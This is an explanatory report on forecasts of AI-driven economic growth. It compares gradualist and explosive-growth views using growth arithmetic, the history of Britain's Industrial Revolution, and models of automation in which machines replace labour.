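# Transformative AI and economic growth: a second industrial revolution or the end of scarcity?

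## Two expectations of what AI will do to the economy

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much richer artificial intelligence (AI) will make the world, and how soon. Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900 (Davidson 2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*). One group expects AI to affect growth roughly as steam power and electricity did, transforming daily life gradually over a generation or two, and much faster in some industries than in others. The other group expects growth of 10%, 30% or even 100% a year within a decade or so, and some of its members expect material scarcity to end.

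### Measuring an economy

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. A bakery contributes the value of its bread minus the cost of the flour and electricity it bought from other firms. The total for all countries is gross world product. "Growth" means the yearly rise in either figure after inflation, sometimes in total and sometimes per person. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, a little faster than the 2% above, because population is still rising and poorer countries are catching up.

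If the bakery bakes more loaves with the same bakers and ovens because somebody found a better way to schedule the baking, its total factor productivity (TFP) has risen. TFP is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of ovens and buildings. In the United States it is about 60 cents of each dollar. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (赵, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, chief economist of the AI company Anthropic, used that figure in a discussion at Harvard in September 2026.

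Much of the economics of automation starts from a task model, which describes production as a long list of tasks, each done by people or by machines. A bakery's tasks include mixing, kneading, baking, serving and bookkeeping, and when it buys a dough mixer, kneading passes from people to machines. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* uses f for the fraction of tasks done by machines and 1 − f for the fraction done by people, so a stock of capital K provides K/f for each automated task. Better AI raises f. Workers are then concentrated in fewer tasks, and the effect on output depends on how well an abundance of one task makes up for a shortage of another.

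### Growth arithmetic

An economy that grows at rate g for t years ends up (1 + g)ᵗ times its starting size, so it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. That is about 35 years at 2% growth and 2.6 years at 30%. Dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives a good approximation for small rates but a somewhat short one for large rates (2.3 years at 30%).

People are bad at this sort of compounding, so the economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first estimating how much richer the country will be in 15 years and then working out the annual growth rate. Someone who expects it to be twice as rich is predicting growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

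If growth takes time to speed up, it has to be even faster later to reach the same total. For example, an economy that grows at the usual 2% a year for five years would then have to grow by about 25% a year for the next ten to be ten times larger at the end of the 15 years.

A jump in the level of output is also different from a lasting rise in its growth rate. If a new tool makes every worker 10% more productive and firms take ten years to adopt it, growth is about one percentage point higher for those ten years and then falls back. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the example of the light bulb, which raises growth while it spreads but not once everybody has it. They contrast it with the dynamo, which generates electric current. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions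 (the refrigerator, the electric motor on each workbench), so its effect on growth lasts much longer. Hardly anyone in this debate expects AI's effect on growth to be as short-lived as the light bulb's.

### Who expects what

Many of the high numbers come from people who build AI systems or used to. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who in February 2026 spoke of growth of about 10–15% a year. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that sustained growth of 10–20% "may be possible". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the coming decade could see growth of 30% a year "and beyond".

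The most extreme figure, 100% growth a year, is Moll and Imas's interpretation of a widely shared post by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic. Douglas advised his readers to start "pricing in economic doublings" for the 2030s, but the words Moll and Imas quote don't specify how long each doubling would take. In an interview, Douglas suggested that AI could add productive capacity equal to another whole world economy by the early 2030s if investment in computing keeps growing fast, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic研究员：2030年代，普通人或比今天的富豪过得更好*. One doubling between 2026 and 2032 would mean growth of about 12% a year, which is close to Amodei's range. Elon Musk endorsed Douglas's post. In September 2026, Musk forecast that AI and robots would more than double the world economy in under ten years, according to Phillips (2026), *Musk Said AI Would Double the World Economy*, which would require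 growth of more than 7% a year.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, is at the other end. In April 2024 he estimated that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Popular accounts often round this to a tenth of a point. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists his estimate along with higher ones, including 0.68 to 1.3 points a year from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel and about 1.5 from Goldman Sachs. These figures are all additions to ordinary growth, whereas Amodei and Aschenbrenner give total growth.

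Moll and Imas give growth figures well above Acemoglu's. They regard growth of 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, call that "already massive", and think rates above 10% are extremely unlikely over the same period. They insist that this is not a forecast, though they have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

The table turns these positions into doubling times, with 2% as the rate of growth without AI.

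| Position | Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2% | 35 years | 1.35 |
| Acemoglu, added to 2% | 2.07% | 34 years | 1.36 |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 14–18 years | 1.8–2.1 |
| Musk, at the least | 7% | 10 years | 2.8 |
| Amodei, lower range | 10–15% | 5–7 years | 4–8 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |
| Douglas, if the doublings are yearly | 100% | 1 year | 32,768 |

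The last column simply carries each rate forward for 15 years, which is further than some of these people have committed themselves.

Neither the lowest nor the highest estimates in the table are very well supported. Acemoglu's estimate is for the AI he could foresee in early 2024, with 4.6% of all tasks affected within a decade. By 2026 Douglas was describing models that finish one or two days' work on their own, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026). Acemoglu's estimate is therefore a poor guide to what much more capable systems would do, and he never meant it as one. Several of the high estimates come from a single sentence in an essay or a post, with no calculation. Others are calculated, but the people who produced them can be cautious about the results. GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI, gives 30% growth by 2035 under its default settings,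 yet its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not personally predict such growth for the United States over the next ten years.

Expectations also differ within AI companies. McCrory, who works for Amodei, estimates that current models, used as they are now, would raise annual labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points. Moll and Imas point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in the scenario labelled "extreme".

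Debate has done little to close the gap. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate prediction) and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster answered 5% and the median AI expert 25%. The institute then had them share their reasoning and paid rewards for predicting the other side's answers. Afterward the experts were still at 25%, and the superforecasters had dropped to 2.5%, according to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). A smaller group later spent 20 to 80 hours each on their opponents' arguments, and their forecasts did not converge either.

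### What the words for powerful AI mean

Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do the full range of cognitive work people do. A single system would come close if it could take over a firm's bookkeeping one month and its legal correspondence the next, learning each job as a good new employee would. Definitions differ in how wide the range must be and how well the AI must perform, but none includes an effect on GDP.

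Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the usual definition of transformative AI in 2016, defined it by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This would include a narrow system that made energy and freight almost free, but not a highly capable one that regulators kept out of use.

Other writers define the term differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes Karnofsky but adds a requirement about ability, that machines do every economically valuable task better than people. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, used the term for AI that makes world output grow by 20–30% a year. Her definition makes extremely fast growth part of what the term means, while under the other two such growth is a prediction that could be wrong. From here on, this report uses Karnofsky's definition.

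Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in the world economy, about ten times today's rate. An economy growing that fast becomes ten times larger in under nine years. Amodei's figure of 10–15% a year would be unprecedented for a rich country but still well below Davidson's threshold.

### The Industrial Revolution as evidence for both sides

People draw opposite lessons from Karnofsky's comparison, so it settles less than one might expect. Korinek (2024) notes in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. Over two centuries, that takes growth of only 1.5% a year, so a technology can remake the world without any single year looking remarkable in the statistics.

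People who hold the gradual view argue that technology can transform life without extreme growth rates. In September 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen replied to an AI researcher who thought US growth could pass 20% within ten years. In *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?*, published on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that electricity, consumer goods and fast travel produced an entirely different world in the half-century after 1870, but that he knew of no extreme GDP or productivity figures from those years.

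The case for fast growth rests on the fact that growth rates have changed before. Economies barely grew for most of history, and anyone extrapolating from that record in 1700 would have badly underestimated the growth that followed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) conclude that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly speed up growth about tenfold, as they say the Industrial Revolution did. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, accepts that growth accelerated sharply then but argues that a comparable break from trend today would raise growth in the leading economies to only about 2.8% a year.

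The two sides can agree on nearly every fact about the past. They disagree about which part of it will recur, the slow spread of new machines or the jump to a growth rate that earlier generations had never seen.

### Capable AI, very fast growth and the end of scarcity

AI could become extremely capable without making the economy grow extremely fast, and the economy could grow extremely fast without ending scarcity. People often treat these three outcomes as one.

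Moll and Imas are the clearest example of accepting the first expectation and rejecting the second. They believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way and will continue, but they do not expect double-digit growth soon, because output also depends on how widely firms automate and on what people keep buying. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a large survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and growth of 2.5% a year. When the experts were asked to assume rapid progress, with AI better than people at many cognitive and physical tasks, they raised their growth forecast only to about 4%. Differences over what very capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the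 spread in their answers than differences over how fast AI would improve.

Very fast growth may not require AGI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* explains that in the GATE model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. This is one model's result, and others differ, but it shows that forecasts of AGI and of explosive growth are separate.

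The end of scarcity, or post-scarcity, goes further still. It is a state in which most goods people want are so abundant that price and income no longer limit who has them. Tap water in a rich city is nearly like this already, since nobody checks the price before filling a glass. Douglas expects the cost of housing and goods to fall towards the cost of the energy needed to make them, and ordinary people to live better than the rich do today.

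Fast growth alone does not end scarcity. Several East Asian economies grew by around 10% a year for long stretches of the twentieth century, and their citizens became far richer but still had to pay rent. The outcome also depends on who receives the new output. In a simulation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, machines take over all work within 20 years and growth reaches 18% a year, while wages fall by about 85%. A family that lived on its wages and owned no shares would become poorer even as the economy grew. Some things may also become more expensive relative to the rest. Korinek mentions energy, food and housing, whose supply depends on land and raw materials that intelligence cannot simply copy. The post-scarcity world that Douglas and his colleague Nicholas Marwell describe depends on somebody first working out how to share the gains.

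## How fast the Industrial Revolution was and what it predicts

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, which also has unusually good records, so most people who look to it for clues about AI use British figures. In the figures Clancy uses, UK GDP per head grew by about 0.07% a year after inflation from 1252 to 1652. Growth then began to accelerate, and averaged about 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913. At the earlier rate, GDP per head took 400 years to rise by a third, compared with 28 years at the later rate.

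Growth of 1% is half of what people in the richest countries now consider normal, but it changed daily life enormously. The historian Wrigley (2003) observes that the request for daily bread in the Lord's Prayer made sense to most people in every generation before the Industrial Revolution. Almost everyone in rich countries today can afford as much bread as they can eat.

### A slow revolution in a few industries

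Historians now see the Industrial Revolution as much less abrupt than they once did. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per head grew by about 1.6% a year in the first three decades of the nineteenth century. Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley reworked the figures in the 1980s, and Crafts put growth in those decades at about 0.5% a year.

Much of the difference comes from cotton. Suppose cotton output grows by 8% a year and everything else by 1%. If cotton makes up 3% of the economy, total growth is 1.2%. A statistician who mistakenly gives cotton a weight of 15% will get about 2%. Crafts and Harley concluded that earlier indexes of industrial output had made this kind of mistake. Their revision also moved some growth to an earlier date. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) points out that if Britain grew more slowly during the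 Industrial Revolution than people had thought, it must have been richer at the start.

The table shows how much different industries contributed to British productivity growth from 1780 to 1860, in percentage points a year. Deirdre McCloskey made her estimates before the revision.

| Industry | McCloskey | Crafts | Harley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Wool and worsted | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
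| Iron | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Canals and railways | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Shipping | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Agriculture | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Everything else | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.19 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

McCloskey and Crafts agree on productivity growth in every industry listed in the table. Their totals differ only because McCloskey attributes 0.55 percentage points of annual productivity growth to the rest of the economy, and Crafts attributes 0.07. In Crafts's estimates, cotton alone supplied a quarter of all productivity growth, while builders, tailors and shopkeepers hardly became more productive.

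Peter Temin objected to this gradualist view in 1997. If only a few industries had progressed, he argued, Britain should have specialised in those and imported its other manufactures, but it went on exporting a wide range of them. Harley and Crafts replied that a country with a growing population and limited farmland had to export many kinds of goods to pay for its food. In his essay *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?*, Davis Kedrosky writes that the gradualists won the argument two decades ago. Gregory Clark, however, still describes a sharp break in *The Industrial Revolution*, with efficiency growth in England rising from close to zero to close to 1% a year within about 50 years of 1800.

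Steam engines took even longer to matter than the word "revolution" suggests. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Crafts calculated in 2004 that steam added only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after the patent. Crafts's method counts the growth in the stock of engines, weighted by their share of national income, plus the productivity gains in the industries that steam transformed. Early engines were few and burned a great deal of coal, so even rapid growth in their number added little to the total. (Electricity and computers also took decades to show up in productivity statistics.)

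The Industrial Revolution is a good precedent for people who expect AI to affect the economy gradually. By 1820, an obviously important machine had been improving for 50 years with almost no measurable effect on national productivity.

### Engels' pause

Wages lagged behind output early in the Industrial Revolution. Robert Allen calculated in 2009 that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages after inflation) rose by only 12%. Wages then grew faster than output, rising by 123% between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90%. Allen called the earlier period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of the English working class in 1845.

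The estimated size of the pause depends on which wage series one uses, and that choice depends largely on how one measures the cost of living. Allen used a series by Charles Feinstein. Clark's series for building workers shows stagnation in the eighteenth century and a sharp increase after 1800, so if Clark is right, wages were already rising in the decades when Allen finds they were stagnant.

Economists also disagree about the cause. Allen argues that the new industries needed a lot of capital. The profit rate doubled in the early nineteenth century, the owners of capital reinvested their profits, and wages took off once enough capital had accumulated. The International Monetary Fund article *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) adds that new technology eventually created new jobs, such as engineers, machine technicians and telephone operators. This effect grew stronger in the second half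 of the nineteenth century, when wages were rising quickly.

If Allen is right, automation can make a country much richer for two generations before most of its workers benefit. Bouscasse and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on population and land.

### England's escape from the limits of land

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all dismissed the possibility of prolonged growth, according to a VoxEU article, even though the Industrial Revolution was starting around them. They had good reason, because nearly everything people used came from land, including food, wool, timber, firewood and fodder for horses. The amount of land was fixed, so a larger population had to farm worse fields and work every field harder, and each extra worker added less output than the one before.

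Paul Bouscasse and colleagues use this reasoning to measure productivity over six centuries. In the simplest version of their model, people produce output Y from land Z and labour L:

Y = A Zᵅ L¹⁻ᵅ

Here A is TFP, and α is the percentage by which output rises when the amount of land rises by 1%. If employers pay workers what the last worker adds to output, the real wage is

W = (1 − α) A (Z/L)ᵅ

With land and productivity fixed, a larger population lowers wages. If α is one half, halving the population raises wages by 41%. Economists can therefore calculate productivity, A, from α, the wage and the population.

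The main data are ten-year averages of building labourers' real wages and of England's population from 1250 to 1860. To estimate α, the economists needed a large change in population unrelated to productivity, so they used the Black Death of 1348. A fuller model, in which population also responds to wages, gave similar results.

Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved England's population and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were about the same as in 1300, so productivity can hardly have changed. After that, population and wages began to rise together, which could not have happened without better methods of production.

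The full estimates show no productivity growth before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Even the last rate is only about 0.5% a year. Growth began long before steam power, and almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, whose political reforms some economists credit with starting it.

These estimates are uncertain. The 2021 version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), put productivity growth at 4% a decade between 1600 and 1810, about twice the published rate. The method also assumes that pre-industrial employers paid competitive wages, which the economists themselves call a strong assumption. Clark's rival series, which he built from wages, rents and returns on capital, shows England no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while the paper's series shows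 it 95% more productive in 1850 than in 1500.

Bouscasse and colleagues' finding about land matters most for the comparison with AI. From 1760 onward they allow α to change, and they use land rents to estimate how much. England's workforce and capital stock were growing fast, which should have made land scarcer and rents much higher, but rents rose only modestly. For example, if output trebles and total rent rises by half, land's share of output halves. They conclude that land was rapidly becoming less important, and they connect this with steam power, because coal takes up far less land than firewood and horses.

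A lower α also makes the returns to extra workers diminish more slowly. Doubling the workforce raises output by 41% when α is one half, but by 87% when α is one tenth. Much of the increase in output growth during the Industrial Revolution came from the fall in α rather than from faster productivity growth. Keeping α fixed would have led to a much larger estimated jump in productivity in 1810.

The same model accounts for Engels' pause. With α at one half, population growth of 10% a decade, roughly England's rate in the late eighteenth century, pushes wages down by nearly 5% a decade, which more than cancels a 2% rise in productivity. On this view, wages stagnated because the number of workers grew so much, not because the owners of machines took most of the gains. If AI systems act like a huge number of additional workers, they could hold wages down in the same way wherever something else,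 such as land, remains scarce.

### From land to labour

*Explosive growth from substitution* uses these findings to argue that AI could cause another takeoff. Towns and early industry grew between 1600 and 1800, but their dependence on land held them back. Steam then allowed the economy to substitute away from land, and growth accelerated. Labour now holds the economy back, and AI might allow the economy to substitute away from that too.

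The essay's two conditions are that AI services become a large majority of the economy and that producing them requires very little labour. The second condition covers the whole supply chain, from chip design to power stations. A data centre that runs without staff still depends on labour if it took thousands of electricians to build. The essay's author knows of no serious attempt to estimate how much labour this supply chain uses, or whether the amount is falling.

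England's flat land rents showed that land was losing importance. The equivalent sign today would be a steep fall in the labour share, which the essay acknowledges has not declined much in the 2020s so far. Labour also has a much wider variety of uses than farmland, so it may be harder to replace. And a technology can be revolutionary without removing the main constraint. Agriculture, for example, greatly increased output but left people as dependent on land as before.

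The essay dates the takeoff to around 1800 and attributes it to steam, but in Crafts's accounts steam contributed almost nothing before 1830. Land rents can show that English land was becoming less important, but not why. People burned coal for heat long before they used much of it in engines. Britain's largest new industry also depended on cotton from American fields, so part of the demand for land had moved abroad.

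A bigger problem for anyone who expects explosive growth is that Britain's income per head grew by only about 1% a year after the country escaped the limits of its land. A defender of the analogy can reply that labour had replaced land as the limit on growth. Workers take about 20 years to raise and train, while factories can produce machines much faster. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a theory of what happens when labour stops being the limit, and we can't use British history to test that theory.

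### Could growth rise more than tenfold again?

A simpler argument for explosive growth relies only on past growth rates, without specifying a mechanism. British growth rose about 15-fold, from 0.07% to 1.02% a year. A 15-fold increase today would raise growth from 2% to about 30%. Few people treat the multiple as a forecast, but many treat it as a reason for humility, since even Smith and Ricardo wrongly ruled out lasting growth.

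The multiple by which growth rose is sensitive to the starting rate because that rate was close to zero. Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts* has growth rising from 0.01% a year to 0.1% around 1750, 1% around 1870 and 2% in modern times. Depending on the dates chosen, growth rose by a factor of 2, 10, 100 or 200. Britain's growth rate rose by only 0.95 percentage points, and the same increase today would raise growth from 2% to about 3%.

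The acceleration was also slow. In Clancy's figures, the growth rate took about two centuries to rise fifteenfold. At the same proportional pace, a growth rate of 2% would reach only about 2.5% after 15 years.

Clancy's own objection is that the new growth rate would have seemed less strange at the time than a tenfold increase would today. Pre-industrial incomes swung sharply from year to year, so years with growth ten times the long-run average, or just 0.7%, were relatively common at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Somebody in 1700 had already seen many years of 1% growth. Years of ten times average growth are much rarer in today's world economy, which has not grown by 20% in any year within living memory.

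He then measures the acceleration in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical distance of a single year's growth from the average. He divides the rise in average growth during the Industrial Revolution by the standard deviation of growth at the time, then multiplies the result by today's standard deviation. For example, using invented standard deviations of 5 percentage points before industrialisation and 4 points today, a rise of 0.95 points during the Industrial Revolution would be about a fifth of a standard deviation, and an equally large shift today would add about 0.8 points. With the real standard deviations, Clancy gets his figure of about 2.8% a year for the leading economies.

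The test assumes that a change in the trend should be judged against the size of yearly swings. In an agricultural economy, those swings came largely from harvests, epidemics and wars, none of which determined how fast industry could grow. Errors in medieval records may also exaggerate the swings, which would make the Industrial Revolution look smaller by comparison. Lasting growth also compounds, unlike a single good year. At 1.02% a year, income per head rose by 90% between 1850 and 1913, whereas at the old rate it would have risen by less than 5%.

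Someone who accepts the substitution argument would go further and say that neither number matters, because weather in the fourteenth century doesn't affect what drives growth in either period. On this view, growth after 1800 depended on how quickly Britain could add workers, machines and coal once land held it back less, and growth after AI would depend on how quickly firms could build computers, robots and power stations.

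That reply successfully rebuts 2.8% as a forecast, but accepting it means giving up the claim that explosive growth is likely because growth once rose fifteenfold. Clancy's test seriously weakens that claim. One can still make the more modest claim that growth can accelerate when an economy escapes an old constraint, but any estimate of the size of that acceleration has to be based on something other than British history.

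### Ten thousand years of growth

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a curve to estimates of world output over thousands of years. Growth on this curve speeds up as the economy gets larger, because more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. If the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. After a first doubling of 1,000 years, the next would take 500 and the one after that 250, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 2,000 years. Roodman's curve reaches infinity this century. An economy cannot become infinite, so the projection means that something would have to change after a period of extraordinary growth.

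In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the underlying data and found most of it extremely unreliable. The classic source is a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution but thinks a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

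A long reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* concedes that the population figures for the year 1 are too uncertain to support conclusions about growth over the following 1,500 years. It still argues that growth accelerated continuously, on the grounds that growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, where the data are better, and that a model with separate jumps needs more parameters to fit the same data. Another comment warns both sides that any curve fits any data if the differences can be dismissed as random error, so a good model's errors must also look random.

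Separate jumps wouldn't rule out explosive growth either. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson modelled history as a series of "growth modes", including farming and industry, each much faster than the last. He calculated that if the next transition resembled the earlier ones, the world economy could start doubling every two weeks or less. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, cites this result to argue that the case for explosive growth would survive Garfinkel's criticism in a somewhat weaker form, but acknowledges that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern. Hanson's figure also rests on very few past transitions, so it is closer to a thought experiment than an estimate.

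Extrapolations of this kind have failed before. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He then predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*).

Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating long before 2025. Davidson attributes this to the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that accompanies rising incomes. For most of history, higher output led to more people, who produced more output and more ideas. In the late nineteenth century, higher output no longer led to more people, and capital and technology could not keep growth accelerating by themselves. Whether growth could accelerate again therefore depends largely on whether AI can take the place of the additional people.

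## How replacing labour with machines could make growth explode

Firms can build more machines but not more workers, and the main argument for very fast growth is that AI could change this. If a bakery with four bakers buys a second oven, it bakes more bread but not twice as much, because the same four people must tend both ovens. A tenth oven adds almost nothing. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

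The same thing happens in a whole economy. Capital earns about 40% of income in the United States. With that share, a standard production formula implies that doubling the capital stock with the same workforce raises output by only 32% (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32). Twice as many machines also cost twice as much to replace when they wear out. As the stock grows, replacements eventually use up everything the country saves, and growth stops unless the workforce grows or technology improves.

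### When firms can build their own workers

Suppose machines could do all the work, including building and repairing other machines. Doubling the capital stock would then double the supply of labour too, so output would also double. Economists write this as

Y = AK

where Y is output, K is capital and A is the output that each unit of capital yields in a year. (In the formula for medieval England, A stood for TFP.) If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate

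g = sA − δ

Suppose an economy saves 20% of its output, its capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5% of that capital wears out each year. A is then 1/2.5, or 0.4, and growth is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year.

The world economy already grows at about 3% a year, but a fully automated economy could keep growing at that rate with no inventions and no extra people. In an economy that still needs workers, growth would slow as capital built up if the workforce and technology stayed fixed. It would stop once capital was worth four years of output, because replacing the 5% of capital that wears out each year would then take the entire 20% of output that people save.

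| Saving rate | Capital, in years of output | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 3% | 23 years |
| 40% | 2.5 | 11% | 7 years |
| 20% | 1 | 15% | 5 years |
| 40% | 1 | 35% | 2.3 years |

Full automation alone is not enough for explosive growth. An economy that saves 20% of its output can grow 30% a year only if its capital stock is worth about seven months of output, so machines would have to become much cheaper or more productive.

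Even the 3% is too high, because it leaves out the cost of the machines that replace people. The 2.5 years of output covers only today's kind of buildings and equipment, which people operate. If each robot cost 18 months of the output of the worker it replaced, total capital would equal four years of output and growth would be zero.

### How good and how cheap the machines must be

Machines don't have to be perfect replacements for people to drive growth by themselves. According to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), it depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour, meaning how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. If it is above 1, a growing stock of machines can drive growth by itself, whatever happens to wages, but if it is below 1, scarce labour eventually limits output however many machines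 there are. Trammell and Korinek put today's value at 1 or less, so AI would have to change how production works rather than just add more of the equipment that firms already use.

The machines must also be able to build more machines quickly. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose robots only built robots and never wore out. Their number would double each year if A were 1 and triple if A were 2. A steady rise in A therefore makes the growth rate keep rising.

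Falling robot prices would make growth explode sooner, but it could happen without them. Suppose a robot that can do any job always costs $1 million. Hardly anyone buys one while wages are low, but ordinary growth raises wages until a robot saves more in wages than it costs. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth is likely at some point as long as such machines are possible at any price. Their argument doesn't establish when, and would hold whether robots became worth buying in 2040 or 2240.

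They also consider land and natural resources, which nobody can build. These earn less than 5% of income today. If that share stayed at 5% and machines did everything else, TFP growth of 1% a year would eventually support output growth of 1%/0.05, or 20% a year. When capital earns only a third of income, the same TFP growth supports output growth of 1.5% a year.

Growth could take a long time to speed up, though. With the same saving, wear and starting capital as in the 3% example, it would begin at about 4%, reach 7% after 50 years and 11% after a century. It rises slowly because the capital needed per unit of output falls only through technical progress, at 1% a year. A sudden fall in the price of machines would make growth rise sooner.

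*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three reasons why growth could still pass 30% soon after AI can replace labour broadly. One is that any number of factories can use the same idea, so an economy that doubles its machines and AI researchers more than doubles its output. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would keep accelerating if doubling machines and AI labour, without any new ideas, raised output by at least 60%. This assumes that automated research yields about the same returns as human research has.

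Automation could also make growth explode through a one-off jump in output. If AI took over 90% of tasks and people concentrated on the other 10%, output could rise 100-fold under fairly cautious assumptions about how much the remaining tasks hold back the rest. That would mean growth of 58% a year if the jump took ten years, but less than 30% if it took more than about 17.

The third argument is the closest to Y = AK. AI workers could simply multiply, even with no new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware able to match a human brain, at about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, cost around $15,000 at 2023 prices. In their model, growth exceeds 30% if the cost of an AI worker is below

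$150,000 × s^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20%, this limit is also about $15,000, so such a worker is just cheap enough.

This model gives growth of 30% a year, compared with 3% in the worked example with the same saving rate, because cheap AI workers greatly reduce the capital that the economy needs. Ignoring wear, as the model does, an economy that saves 20% of its output can grow by 30% only if its total capital is worth just eight months of output. The most productive split puts 70% of that capital into AI workers, which leaves buildings and ordinary equipment worth less than three months of output, compared with two and a half years in the example. Extra staff can make up for some missing equipment, for instance by keeping a factory running all night, but a hospital could not manage with a twelfth of its beds however many staff it had.

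The $15,000 figure is also uncertain. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which is within the range of expert estimates, the cost rises to $150,000 and people would have to save their entire income to reach 30% growth. Cheaper hardware would help, and Erdil and Besiroglu expected its price to halve about every two and a half years. However, they didn't include robots in their calculation. They mention that an industrial welding robot costs about $100,000, and adding one to each AI worker would raise the required saving rate from 20% to 83%. Many jobs need no robot, and mass production should make robots cheaper, but the calculation without them applies to an economy of office work.

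### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu also rate nine objections by how likely each is to prevent explosive growth, assuming that AI can replace most human labour.

| Objection | Their reply | Will it block explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | The gains from using it would be enormous, and restrictions would have to last for decades almost everywhere | Unlikely |
| Land, energy and other inputs are limited | The economy could grow about 100-fold first | Unlikely |
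| Automation will be slow | Even 30 to 40 years would be very slow, and the last tasks automated bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
| People will have to supervise unreliable AI | This would matter only if about a quarter of tasks stayed with people and other work could hardly make up for them | Unlikely |
| Statistics will miss the growth | Free online services add only hundredths of a percentage point to measured US growth | Unlikely |
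| Research may be harder than expected | AI workers could still multiply | Very unlikely |
| Customers will prefer human work | Output could still rise about eightfold on pessimistic assumptions | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them let firms build labour | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits growth | Those limits are still very far away | Very unlikely |

If each of nine obstacles had an independent 10% chance of blocking explosive growth, there would be a 61% chance that at least one did. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the obstacles are not independent, since AI capable of getting round one would probably get round others. If AGI arrives this century, they put the odds of explosive growth this century at roughly even, and they consider any estimate below 20% unreasonable.

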